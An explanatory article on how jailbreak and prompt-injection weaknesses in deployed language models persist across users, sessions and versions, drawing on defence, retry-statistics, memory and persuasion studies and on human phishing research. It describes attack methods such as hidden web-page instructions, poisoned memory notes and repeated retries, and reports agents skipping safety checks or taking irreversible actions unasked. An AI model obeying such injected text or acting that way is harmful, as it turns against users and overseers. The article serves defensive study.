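# How adversarial weaknesses in deployed language models persist across users and over time

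## What a deployed language model consists of and what counts as a weakness

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers that training fixes before release. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use the same weights for everyone on a given version of a model rather than training a separate copy for each customer.

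Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and ignore certain instructions, and they add further checks around the models. A weakness is a class of inputs that makes a deployed model follow requests or instructions its developer meant it to refuse or ignore. Since all users share the same weights, a weakness that one person finds may be exploitable by other people and in other conversations. It may remain exploitable for as long as that version is in service, and sometimes in later versions. How long it lasts, and for whom, depends on which parts of the system an attack has to get past.

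### The path of one request

When a user types a question into a chat app, the text may first go through an input classifier, a separate model that only scores how likely a request is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the request there. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic built such a classifier for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) by further training a language model on synthetic examples, which other models had written from a list of permitted and restricted subjects.

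The service then assembles the text that the main model will process. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions on tone, permitted topics and available tools that the developer or a business building on the model puts before every conversation. The conversation so far comes next, and the service has to supply it again each time because the model's weights don't store earlier turns. Some apps also insert stored memory, which consists of notes from the user's earlier sessions that the app keeps outside the model. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, regardless of who wrote each part.

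The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, given that sequence. The service draws one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The draw is usually random, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. Some models let the customer adjust this randomness, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026).

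While the response streams out, an output classifier checks it. At every token, the classifier that Sharma and colleagues built estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, and the service cuts the stream once this score crosses a threshold. It can miss a response that looks innocent alone and is harmful only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the response together with the request. To save computation, it put a classifier that needs less of it in front and passed on only the traffic that this first stage flagged, about 10%. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe instead of a separate language model. The probe is a small formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes while producing each token. It depends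 on that model's weights, so a new version of the model will generally need a new probe.

The last part is account monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as layers of one defence, and describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company rates as higher risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a further feature that combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes an in-depth investigation for the small share of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same weights and get different responses, because the service holds different information about their accounts.

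### What users share and how fast it can change

| Part | Same for all users? | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, within one version | Only with a new version |
| Input and output classifiers | Mostly; settings may differ by account or access programme | Whenever the provider retrains them or moves a threshold |
| System prompt | Within one app; other apps have their own | Whenever its author edits the text |
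| Conversation history | No | At every turn |
| Stored memory | No | Whenever the app or the user saves or deletes a note |
| Sampling settings | Usually; some models let customers choose | At any time, though each random draw differs anyway |
| Account monitoring | Common rules, separate records | Continuously |

The model, which all users share, is also the slowest part to change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study of attack detectors, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat the deployed model as fixed and let the defender update only the detector. They do so because retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks, whereas they could retrain their detector every week.

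Whether two requests reach the same weights depends on the model name the customer uses. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot without the customer changing anything. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID stay constant for the ID's lifetime, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, even undated names refer to snapshots. For earlier models, undated names were aliases, and in 2025 Anthropic typically redirected them within a week of releasing a new snapshot.

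OpenAI offers an alias, chat-latest, that points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so anyone who tested an attack through that name in July and again in October was testing two different models. Behavior can also change under a name that looks fixed. On 25 September, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handle images, left both names unchanged, and advised customers whose work involves images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also cautions that, in published comparisons, its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

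Every version eventually goes out of service. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and a shut-down model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Attackers can therefore target a given snapshot through that API only until it is shut down.

### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging input so that a model's safeguards fail. For example, a developer might tell a homework helper never to give the final answer to a sum. The helper refuses when a pupil asks for the answer outright, but gives it when another pupil asks for a short story in which a shopkeeper reads the answer aloud.

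Developers differ on which safeguards a prompt must get around to count as a jailbreak. In its system card, OpenAI uses the word for prompts that get around the model's refusal training, and it runs its jailbreak tests on the main model without the safeguards used in production. Anthropic, in a 2026 post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, applies the word to safeguards in general, which include classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. An attack may therefore succeed against the model alone and still fail against the deployed service. The service can also fail when its classifiers work correctly. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one report looked at first like a complete success for the attacker, but the team traced it to an error in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged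 the response.

A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. If the shopkeeper story also brought out answers in history and chemistry, pupils could share it and change only the question. Piet and colleagues write a malicious prompt as $x = e \parallel p$, where an exploit $e$ (the wording that defeats the safeguards) is joined to a payload $p$ (the request itself). Users can copy a universal exploit instead of working out a new jailbreak for each payload. In 2023 a public website collected such exploits and let its users vote on them.

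Researchers have not agreed on how wide the range of queries must be. Sharma and colleagues require detailed and specific answers to the "vast majority" of queries in one domain, reasoning that a novice attempting a long technical process would need reliable help at most of its steps. Cunningham and colleagues require only a "majority", and this difference considerably changes how many attacks count. Their red-teamers (people whom a developer invites to attack its own system) tested Anthropic's older pair of classifiers and found 13 attacks that answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. All 13 meet the "majority" condition, but only four answered all eight questions.

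Anthropic has since proposed grading breadth on a scale, from techniques that work on a single target to those that generalise across many tasks, which seems more sensible. Current counts are hard to compare. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, but "universal" there means only that a jailbreak works consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries, so that number is not comparable with the earlier counts of 13 and four.

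Prompt injection targets the user. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes, usually without the user knowing that an attack is under way. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a bread recipe from a page that contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI to praise one brand of flour. If the praise appears in the summary, the injection has worked. OpenAI calls this the "indirect" kind and also counts a "direct" kind, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions. Because the direct kind overlaps heavily with jailbreaking, the term "prompt injection" is best kept for the indirect kind.

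The usual measure for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. Sharma and colleagues instead reported the refusal rate. In automated tests, their system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with their improved classifiers, compared with 14% without classifiers. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide of November 2026, reports that the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% with Anthropic's classifiers, over 10,000 prompts.

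Such a figure means little unless the reader knows how responses were judged and how many attempts the attacker had. Sharma and colleagues had one model list the points that a harmful answer would contain and another count how many of them a response supplied. In the human tests, they set the threshold at half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. One of OpenAI's tests gives the attacker *n* attempts, and the defending model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*, which is a much harder standard than an average over single attempts.

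Getting past the safeguards does not guarantee the attacker a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, first plainly and then under two attacks that disguise both the request and the response. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A judge that checks only for refusals would score both attacks the same.

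### Four questions inside the word "persistence"

People who call an attack persistent may mean any of four things, and the same attack can pass one test and fail the next.

Persistence may mean that an attack that works for one user also works for another. Both users get the same weights and, within one app, the same system prompt. Their stored memory and account risk ratings can differ, so an attack that fails for the second user may have failed because of a stricter setting rather than a different model.

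People who say an attack persists may mean that the attack works in a new session, without the earlier conversation history. An attacker can simply paste in a single-message attack again, but has to rebuild one that develops over many exchanges from the start. The app's memory of the user and the provider's safety signals from earlier conversations can carry over, though the safety signals work against the attacker.

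A third meaning is that the attack still works on the same version months later. Aliases cause the most confusion here, because an alias may have moved to a new snapshot, in which case the test covers a different version. If the name refers to a fixed snapshot and the attack now fails, the most likely explanation is a change in the classifiers or other components around the model, because the weights alone would still respond as they did before.

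Finally, the attack may work on the next version, which has new weights and often new classifiers and a new system prompt. Developers partly check for this. OpenAI, for example, reruns the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods against each new model. But these reruns cover only the attacks the company has on file, and because a weakness is a class of inputs, other inputs in the class may still work when those attacks fail.

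### Planted backdoors and saved instructions

Two other things last in a deployed system and are easy to confuse with a weakness of this kind.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants during training, for instance by adding altered examples to the data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen trigger. A harmless backdoor might make a translation model end its output with "ahoy" whenever a text mentions a particular lighthouse. A backdoor is stored in the weights, so it reaches every user of that version, as an ordinary weakness can. Unlike an ordinary weakness, it requires someone who knows the trigger in advance and has some access to the training process. An outsider can find an ordinary weakness by trying inputs on the finished model.

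The other is a malicious instruction saved in one user's memory. Suppose the bread page had contained an instruction to remember that this user always wants that brand of flour, and the app had saved the note. Each later session would then begin with the note already in the text, and the assistant would keep recommending the flour. This might continue even after the provider changed models, because the note is stored outside the weights. But the note is not a property of the model. It affects only this user, and deleting it stops the recommendations. Every user of that model version shares the weakness that let the page's instruction through, and deleting one user's note does not fix it.

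## Why the same attack works for different users and in new sessions

A language model's weights don't change when it answers a request. A jailbreak attempt therefore leaves no trace in them, whether it succeeds or fails, unlike a trick tried on a clerk, who can remember it and be on guard the next time. If another person sends the same text in the same app, with nothing stored about them, it goes to the same model in the same condition.

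Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, a study of assistants with memory, write the process as

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, r)$$

Here $\pi$ is the fixed model, $x$ is the new input, $r$ is what the app has retrieved from memory, and $y$ is the response, which the service draws at random from the distribution on the right. The system prompt and earlier turns of the conversation are also part of the input. Two users with the same input and sampling settings draw from the same distribution, though they will often get different responses.

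So an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the share of responses in that distribution that a judge would count as harmful. An attack with $p = 0.02$ fails 98 times in 100. A refusal doesn't change $p$, though a user who tries the attack once and gets a refusal may conclude that the provider has fixed the problem.

Most of the randomness depends on a setting called temperature. At zero, the service always picks the most probable token, so repeating a prompt should produce the same response. However, *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that some models still varied their output at zero. Higher temperatures allow less probable responses. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one attack on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, succeeded 2% of the time at temperature zero and 20% at temperature one.

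### How retries add up

Suppose an attacker makes $k$ tries, each in a new session. Each try fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.02$ and $k = 100$, the chance that every try fails is $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The chance of success passes 50% at 35 tries. These odds don't depend on who makes the tries. If a hundred people each try the attack once, the chance that it works for at least one of them is also about 87%.

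This calculation applies to a single prompt with a known $p$. Published attack success rates are usually averages over many harmful requests, and putting an average into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose that half the prompts in a test set have $p = 0.04$ and the other half have $p = 0$. The average is still 0.02. After 100 tries each, about 98% of the first half and none of the second half have succeeded at least once, or about 49% of all the prompts.

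| Tries per prompt | Every prompt has p = 0.02 | Half have p = 0.04, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A test with one try per prompt can't distinguish these two cases. Whenever prompts differ in their success rate $p$, a prediction based on the average rate overstates how often retries will succeed. This is because $(1-p)^k$, the chance that all $k$ tries fail, is a convex function of $p$ for $k$ above one, so its average over unequal values of $p$ is larger than its value at the average $p$. Read directly, the single-try average understates the success of repeated attempts, since an attacker with a hundred tries has a success rate far above 2% in both columns.

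Real prompts differ greatly in how often a single try succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed jailbreak attempts from 2024 on 159 harmful requests, against models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The results for each request followed the formula above. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, because a small fraction of requests had extremely low single-try success rates and needed very many tries. Llama 3 8B was the exception. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of tries, so it had no such group of requests, and its average rose faster.

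If the spread matters this much, a tester should estimate it as well as the average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by fitting a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of individual requests. They derive that, for large $N$, the share of requests that have never succeeded after $N$ tries shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a $p$ close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, if a tester makes ten times as many tries, about 40% of the remaining requests still never succeed.

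Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They also tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower single-try success rate was ahead by the fifteenth try. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law, but agrees that averaging over unequal rates produces an approximate power law.

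### Ten tries with an identical prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues analysed attempts whose wording changed slightly each time. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, instead repeated each prompt word for word. He took 60 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and sent each one to three small open models in a fresh conversation, stopping at the first success or after ten tries. He analysed the results using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a relapse. Here, "time" is the number of tries, and a prompt "survives" until the model complies with it.

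| Model | Prompts surviving 5 tries | Prompts surviving 10 tries | Expected at 10 if all prompts had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% | 32% |

The last column is the square of the five-try figure, since under a single shared $p$ the second five tries would be as damaging as the first five. For Phi-3 Mini, the second five were much less damaging. Topol describes the same pattern as a falling hazard, where the hazard is the chance that a prompt which has survived so far will succeed on the next try. He suggests that the model's guardrails weaken during a critical window of early tries, and that resetting the context could help.

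This interpretation seems wrong. Topol's protocol gives each try a fresh context, and the weights are fixed, so the model can't weaken between the first try and the sixth. The simpler explanation is that the prompts differ in $p$. Those with a high $p$ succeed early and drop out, leaving those with a low $p$, so the hazard falls even though no prompt's $p$ changes. For the other two models, Topol recorded only six and four successes, too few to say much about the shape of the curve.

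The judge was also unreliable, disagreeing with human labels in 17.1% of 749 labelled cases and giving an inconclusive rating in a further 6.4%. Because Topol stopped at the first success, each extra try gave the judge another chance to count a harmless response as harmful. Topol calls the study preliminary, and it appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop. It shows that verbatim repetition can work on small models running without a provider's classifiers, but its figures don't apply to a commercial service.

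An inconsistent judge can also make a stable weakness look unreliable. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, measured success fell by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge changing its verdicts and isn't evidence that the attacks were unreliable.

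### What differs between users

So far, the input has been the same for every user. In a real service, it often varies. Some differences change $p$, while others only affect whether, or how often, a user can send the attack to a given model.

| Source of variation | Does it change the weakness or only access to it? |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The weakness: the text is part of the input and can move p |
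| Custom instructions (standing preferences that a user writes in the settings) | The weakness, if the app adds them to the input |
| Stored memory | The weakness, for that user |
| Conversation history | The weakness, within that conversation |
| Tool access | Both: tool results join the input, and an attack that needs a tool can't reach an account without it |
| Routing between models | Access: each model keeps its own weaknesses, and the router decides which model responds |
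| Staged rollout | Access: for a while, some users reach the new version and others the old one |
| Account ban | Access only |

### The system prompt

Park and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on the model's "operational state", meaning its condition after processing everything that comes before the harmful request. In principle this includes conversation history, personalisation and tool use, but they varied only the system prompt. Their main experiment compared a default prompt with five others that each described a personality, such as outgoing or anxious. None of these prompts was meant to affect safety.

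They tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024 with three attacks and 50 harmful requests. They prepared each attack under the default prompt and reused it unchanged under the others, at temperature zero so that random sampling would not affect the comparison. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt raised the success rate above the default. In the most extreme case, the success rate of an attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Personality prompts can also lower the success rate, which fell from 54% to 2% for a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Without any attack, the models refused every harmful request under all six prompts.

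The personality prompts had no consistent ranking. On Llama-2-7B, the prompt describing a conscientious person produced the 56-point rise for one attack, a four-point rise for another, and no rise for the third. An app developer therefore can't rely on a "safe" personality to help against attacks in general.

Prompts that people use in practice had similar effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role descriptions from a public collection, such as tutor, editor and data analyst, and tested them with one attack on two models. On Llama-2-13B, where the default rate was 14%, the roles produced rates from 4% to 64%. On Llama-2-7B, where the default rate was 2%, all 15 roles raised it, to between 10% and 86%. The data analyst role produced a rate of 74% on Llama-2-7B and 12% on Llama-2-13B.

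These large swings are not universal. For three of the seven models, one of the attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time under all six main prompts, so users of any app built on those models would have found much the same weakness. The 58% result also depends on the requests. A larger set of 520 requests from the same source gave a similar result, with the rate rising from 1.5% to 54%. On two other test sets, the same attack on the same model had a success rate of zero under every prompt, even with a keyword-based judge that tends to overcount successes. Since all seven models are old and small by current standards, the study is better evidence that the system prompt can matter than of how much it matters in today's services.

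The model's weights are fixed, but a few sentences about personality in the system prompt change the numbers that the model computes from the input. Park and colleagues trained a simple probe on these numbers, taken just before the response began, to separate successful attacks from failed ones. Personality prompts that moved the numbers further towards the "success" side also had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. This fits the idea that a model with the same weights can be closer to or further from refusing, depending on the earlier text in the input, though it does not prove that the shift causes the failures.

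Attackers gained little from knowing the system prompt in advance. When the team prepared one of the attacks again with each personality prompt in place, success rates stayed within 12 percentage points of the original version's, and the attack text was identical in about 80% of cases. An attack prepared on one app may therefore work on another whose system prompt the attacker has never seen, with a success rate that depends mostly on that prompt.

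*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which reran classic psychology experiments on language models, also reports that either of its two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with having none. However, it tested socially sensitive tasks, not jailbreaks. Researchers have paid less attention to custom instructions. The closest evidence comes from the 15 roles that users had written and shared, but Park and colleagues placed those in the system prompt.

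### Memory and personal details

Stored memory can change whether a model refuses a harmful request, even when every memory is true and harmless. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) tested five models on the same harmful requests, without jailbreaks, both with and without memories of everyday conversations. The tests used five memory systems, each limited to three retrieved memories per request.

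Average compliance rose in every combination. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of requests without memory and 24.5% to 29.3% with memory. The reported relative increases range from 15.8% for GPT-4o-mini, which went from about 23% to 27%, to 243.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 9% to about 31%.

Guo and colleagues think the memories supply an innocent reason for the request. To test this, they gave some users extra conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or illness, without changing the harmful requests. Compliance rose mainly for requests related to the theme and stayed level or fell for others. This suggests the content of the memories matters more than their number.

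Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found the opposite effect with a different kind of personal information. He gave tool-using models 176 tasks, each preceded by a short biography of someone with an ordinary office job and a few hobbies. Another version added a sentence disclosing a mental health condition. Most models refused harmful tasks more often. GPT-5.2, for instance, refused 48.9% of them with no biography, 52.8% with one and 59.1% with the disclosure. Many of these shifts were modest, and not all remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Refusals of harmless tasks rose too, from 27.8% to 46% for Claude Opus 4.5.

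With a simple jailbreak added, the extra caution became unreliable. GPT-5.2's refusal rate rose from 56.8% to 64.2% with the biography but was 56.2% with the disclosure. DeepSeek 3.2 refused nothing in any of the three conditions, so knowing something about the user made practically no difference to whether the jailbreak worked on it.

Both studies included DeepSeek 3.2, and without a jailbreak, personal information had opposite effects on it. Memory made the model more compliant in Guo and colleagues' tests, while the biography in Yildirim's lowered its average score for completing harmful tasks from 38.9% to 32.1%. The choice of model therefore can't explain the disagreement, which most likely comes from the content of the personal information. Memories that resemble a harmful request can make the request look innocent, while a remark about watching films can't. However, the tasks also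 differed, and Yildirim put the biography directly into the user's message instead of using a memory system. Neither study supports a general rule that personalisation makes a model more or less safe.

Memory also grows, so one user's assistant can become less safe over several months without any change to the weights. This effect is hard to separate from changes in the material the assistant handles. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, covering the period before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an assistant without memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

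The team therefore froze the assistant's memory at several lengths and asked the same questions at each. They counted a violation only if the assistant with memory gave an unsafe response, the one without memory gave a safe one, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. Violations still tended to rise as memory accumulated. Shuffling the order of past tasks suggested that the main cause was the accumulated content rather than its order. This fits Guo and colleagues' results, since a longer history is more likely to contain something relevant to a given request.

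Those tests involved no attacker, so they measured ordinary mistakes rather than jailbreaks. The same is true of *The Memory Trap* (2026), which compared agents in fresh sessions with and without memory of harmless past interactions. With memory, the agents took irreversible actions without asking and sometimes skipped safety checks.

### Conversation history

The retry formula assumes that each try starts fresh, so it doesn't hold within one conversation, where each new input contains the earlier messages, including the model's own refusals. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that when an adversarial user kept the conversation going, all the models tested became substantially more likely to comply with harmful requests they had first refused.

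A safety classifier rated a growing share of the user's messages as safe while the models' responses got worse, so the messages were not becoming more openly harmful. One possible reason is that once a model starts going along with a harmful aim, its own earlier responses make further compliance more likely. The classifier may also have missed harmful intent that was only clear from the context.

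The changing transcript can therefore make a model seem less resistant as a long conversation goes on, though the model itself stays the same. A new session without memory starts again at the original $p$.

### Tools, routing, rollouts and bans

An assistant's tools affect both how vulnerable it is and whether an attack can reach it. An assistant that can't open web pages can't read instructions hidden in them, so users without browsing aren't exposed to that kind of prompt injection. When an assistant can browse, each page it opens becomes part of its input and may change its later responses. Tools also let a successful attack lead to actions as well as text. Yildirim's tasks, for example, scored models on how much of a harmful job they completed, so a model that agreed to help but then failed at the work scored low.

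Routing and staged rollouts complicate testing because two people using the same product at the same moment can reach different models. If an attack works for only one of them, it may be fully reliable on that person's model and useless on the other. Routing may also depend on what a user writes. Yildirim mentions this as one possible reason why a mental health disclosure changed refusals, though he could not test it from outside. Public measurements of how routing, rollouts or bans affect attack success appear to be lacking.

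Banning an account reduces the number of attempts, $k$, but doesn't change $p$, the chance that each attempt succeeds. If a provider bans an account after ten attempts, an attack with $p = 0.02$ has about an 18% chance of working before the ban, compared with 87% over a hundred attempts. This is an obstacle for one person. But if ten users each make ten attempts, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and the others then know which text is worth repeating.

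## How this differs from human susceptibility to manipulation

One user's successful jailbreak is useful to other users because they all reach the same model. The claim that a model's weaknesses are fixed, unlike a person's, depends on four premises about people: they differ from one another, each of them varies from day to day, they remember past deceptions and learn from them, and nobody can reset them and try again.

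The best evidence comes from research on phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks its recipient into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their staff and record who clicks, which gives researchers large field studies. These studies support some of the premises much better than others.

### People differ from one another

Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The rounds used ten different emails, and an employee failed a round by clicking the link. Failure rates ranged from 1.8% for an email about a suspended account to 30.8% for one about vacation policy.

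The share of employees who had ever failed rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. If some employees were gullible and the rest were safe, the most convincing email would have caught nearly all the gullible ones, and the share would have levelled off at about 31%.

Failures were somewhat concentrated in particular people, which doesn't fit the assumption that everyone is equally susceptible. If every employee had had the average chance of clicking on each email, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once and only about 1% four times or more. The actual figures were 56% and 3.5%. Ho and colleagues also cite research by Gordon and colleagues, which found that employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years kept failing more often than other employees, even after a compulsory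 course.

People differ in how easily they are manipulated, but whether someone is fooled also depends a lot on which deceptive email they get. By contrast, two users of the same model version face the same weaknesses unless something in the input differs, such as the system prompt or stored memory.

### One person varies from day to day

This premise is plausible, but the phishing trials provide only indirect evidence for it. Employees in San Diego got a different email nearly every month. Someone who resisted seven and clicked on the eighth may have been tired or in a hurry that day, or the eighth email may have been more convincing. One group did get the same email in months two and eight. Ho and colleagues reached the same overall results with and without the repeat, but those results don't show whether the same individuals clicked both times.

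The same prompt can fail against a model in the morning and succeed in the afternoon, even though its probability of success hasn't changed. People also respond inconsistently, but a person's susceptibility may have changed between attempts for reasons an attacker can't see.

### How much people learn

The San Diego trial also tested how well people learn from their mistakes. The medical centre randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 each. In four groups, anyone who clicked immediately saw a page explaining that the email was a simulation and how to avoid falling for another. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message. If people learn well from their mistakes, the four trained groups should have done much better than the control group.

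Employees who received phishing training did only slightly better than the control group, with an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 31% fell for the vacation notice, as did between 30% and 32% of each trained group. Employees also had to take a security course every year, and Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked.

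Part of the explanation is that few people read the training page. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who hadn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues leave the question open, though they doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who completed a static page of advice showed no such benefit.

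In an earlier trial that Ho and colleagues review, Lain and colleagues sent eight simulated phishing emails to 14,000 employees of a large organisation over 15 months. Employees who received training after clicking went on to fall for the simulated emails more often than those who received none.

People can learn more than this when they give the subject their full attention. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) studied a German state surveying office whose staff attended a compulsory security tutorial of three to four hours. Volunteers judged 20 email screenshots, half of them phishing. To see how long the benefit lasted, the team tested a different group of 34 to 72 employees on each date.

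| Time of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | Recognised 62% of phishing emails |
| Straight after | Recognised 80% |
| Four months after | Still significantly better than before at telling phishing from legitimate email |
| Six and eight months after | No longer significantly better |

The groups were small, so the loss of statistical significance doesn't prove that the benefit had disappeared. Employees reminded at six months with a short video or interactive examples still did significantly better than the untrained group at twelve months, though the video and interactive groups had only 17 and 12 members by then.

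The German results are close to a best case because the volunteers knew they were looking for phishing, whereas people at work are trying to get through their email. The gap between the two studies suggests that people can learn to recognise deception but often don't use or keep what they have learned, which counts against any claim that human targets adapt well.

However, the San Diego trial measured whether falling for one email protects someone against a different one, which is a harder test than recognising the same email a second time. An employee who has just read that the vacation notice was fake would probably recognise it if it arrived again the next day, but a model's weights keep no record of a trick that has just worked on it.

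### Trying again

The fourth premise, that nobody can reset a person, makes the most practical difference. Suppose a fraudster has a script that always deceives the same 50 people out of 1,000 and never deceives the rest. The fraudster gains nothing by repeating it, because everyone it can deceive has already fallen for it. But if a jailbreak works on a model in 5% of independent tries, an attacker who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

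| Number of tries | Share of the 1,000 people deceived at least once | Chance of at least one success against the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |

The model's figures apply to any user who sends the same input, whereas each of the 950 resistant people is safe from this script no matter how often they receive it.

Real people fall somewhere between these two cases. The share of San Diego employees who had ever failed rose with each round, but it took eight months and a series of different emails to reach 56%. An attacker can send a model the same prompt 60 times in an afternoon, each time in a new session.

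Fraudsters can also get good odds by changing targets. If 50 people in 1,000 are susceptible, an email to 60 of them chosen at random has about a 95% chance of reaching at least one who is. If a single click is enough to let an attacker in, differences between people therefore do little to protect an organisation, though they do more to protect any particular person.

Attackers can also reuse a successful attack more reliably on a model than on people. A fraudster who deceives one of 1,000 employees learns that the script can work, but not which of the other 999 will fall for it. When a user jailbreaks a model, other users can try the same text on that model with the same chance of success.

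Failed attempts on people also carry a risk for the attacker, because the target may tell someone. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that a minority of employees report suspicious mail quickly, which might make such reports an effective defence against mass phishing. With a model, only the provider's monitoring can catch failed attempts. The model itself does nothing to stop retries, but account bans and usage limits can restrict their number.

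### Lasting human biases, and models that share them

Many human weaknesses also last, although the word "fixed" suggests that they are temporary. Ho and colleagues note that phishing was still the largest source of successful breaches in a 2023 IBM study, at 16%, despite 20 years of research into filtering malicious email. Almost a third of the San Diego employees fell for the vacation notice, even though they knew that their employer ran phishing tests. People may learn to recognise one message, but deference to authority or a habit of acting quickly on news about one's job can remain exploitable for generations.

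Language models appear to have picked up some of these tendencies. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including authority, commitment (the wish to act consistently with what one has already agreed to) and unity (a sense of shared identity). They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle and request, they compared a prompt that used the principle with a control prompt that didn't.

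Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with persuasion. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (Schneier, 2025) reports that compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult request and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug request.

The team has since replaced this preliminary study with a larger one on newer models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, so each model wrote out intermediate steps before responding. The researchers asked about six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

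Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The effect ranged from 7 percentage points for liking and reciprocity to 36 for commitment, though Meincke and colleagues warn that these differences depend heavily on how they worded each prompt.

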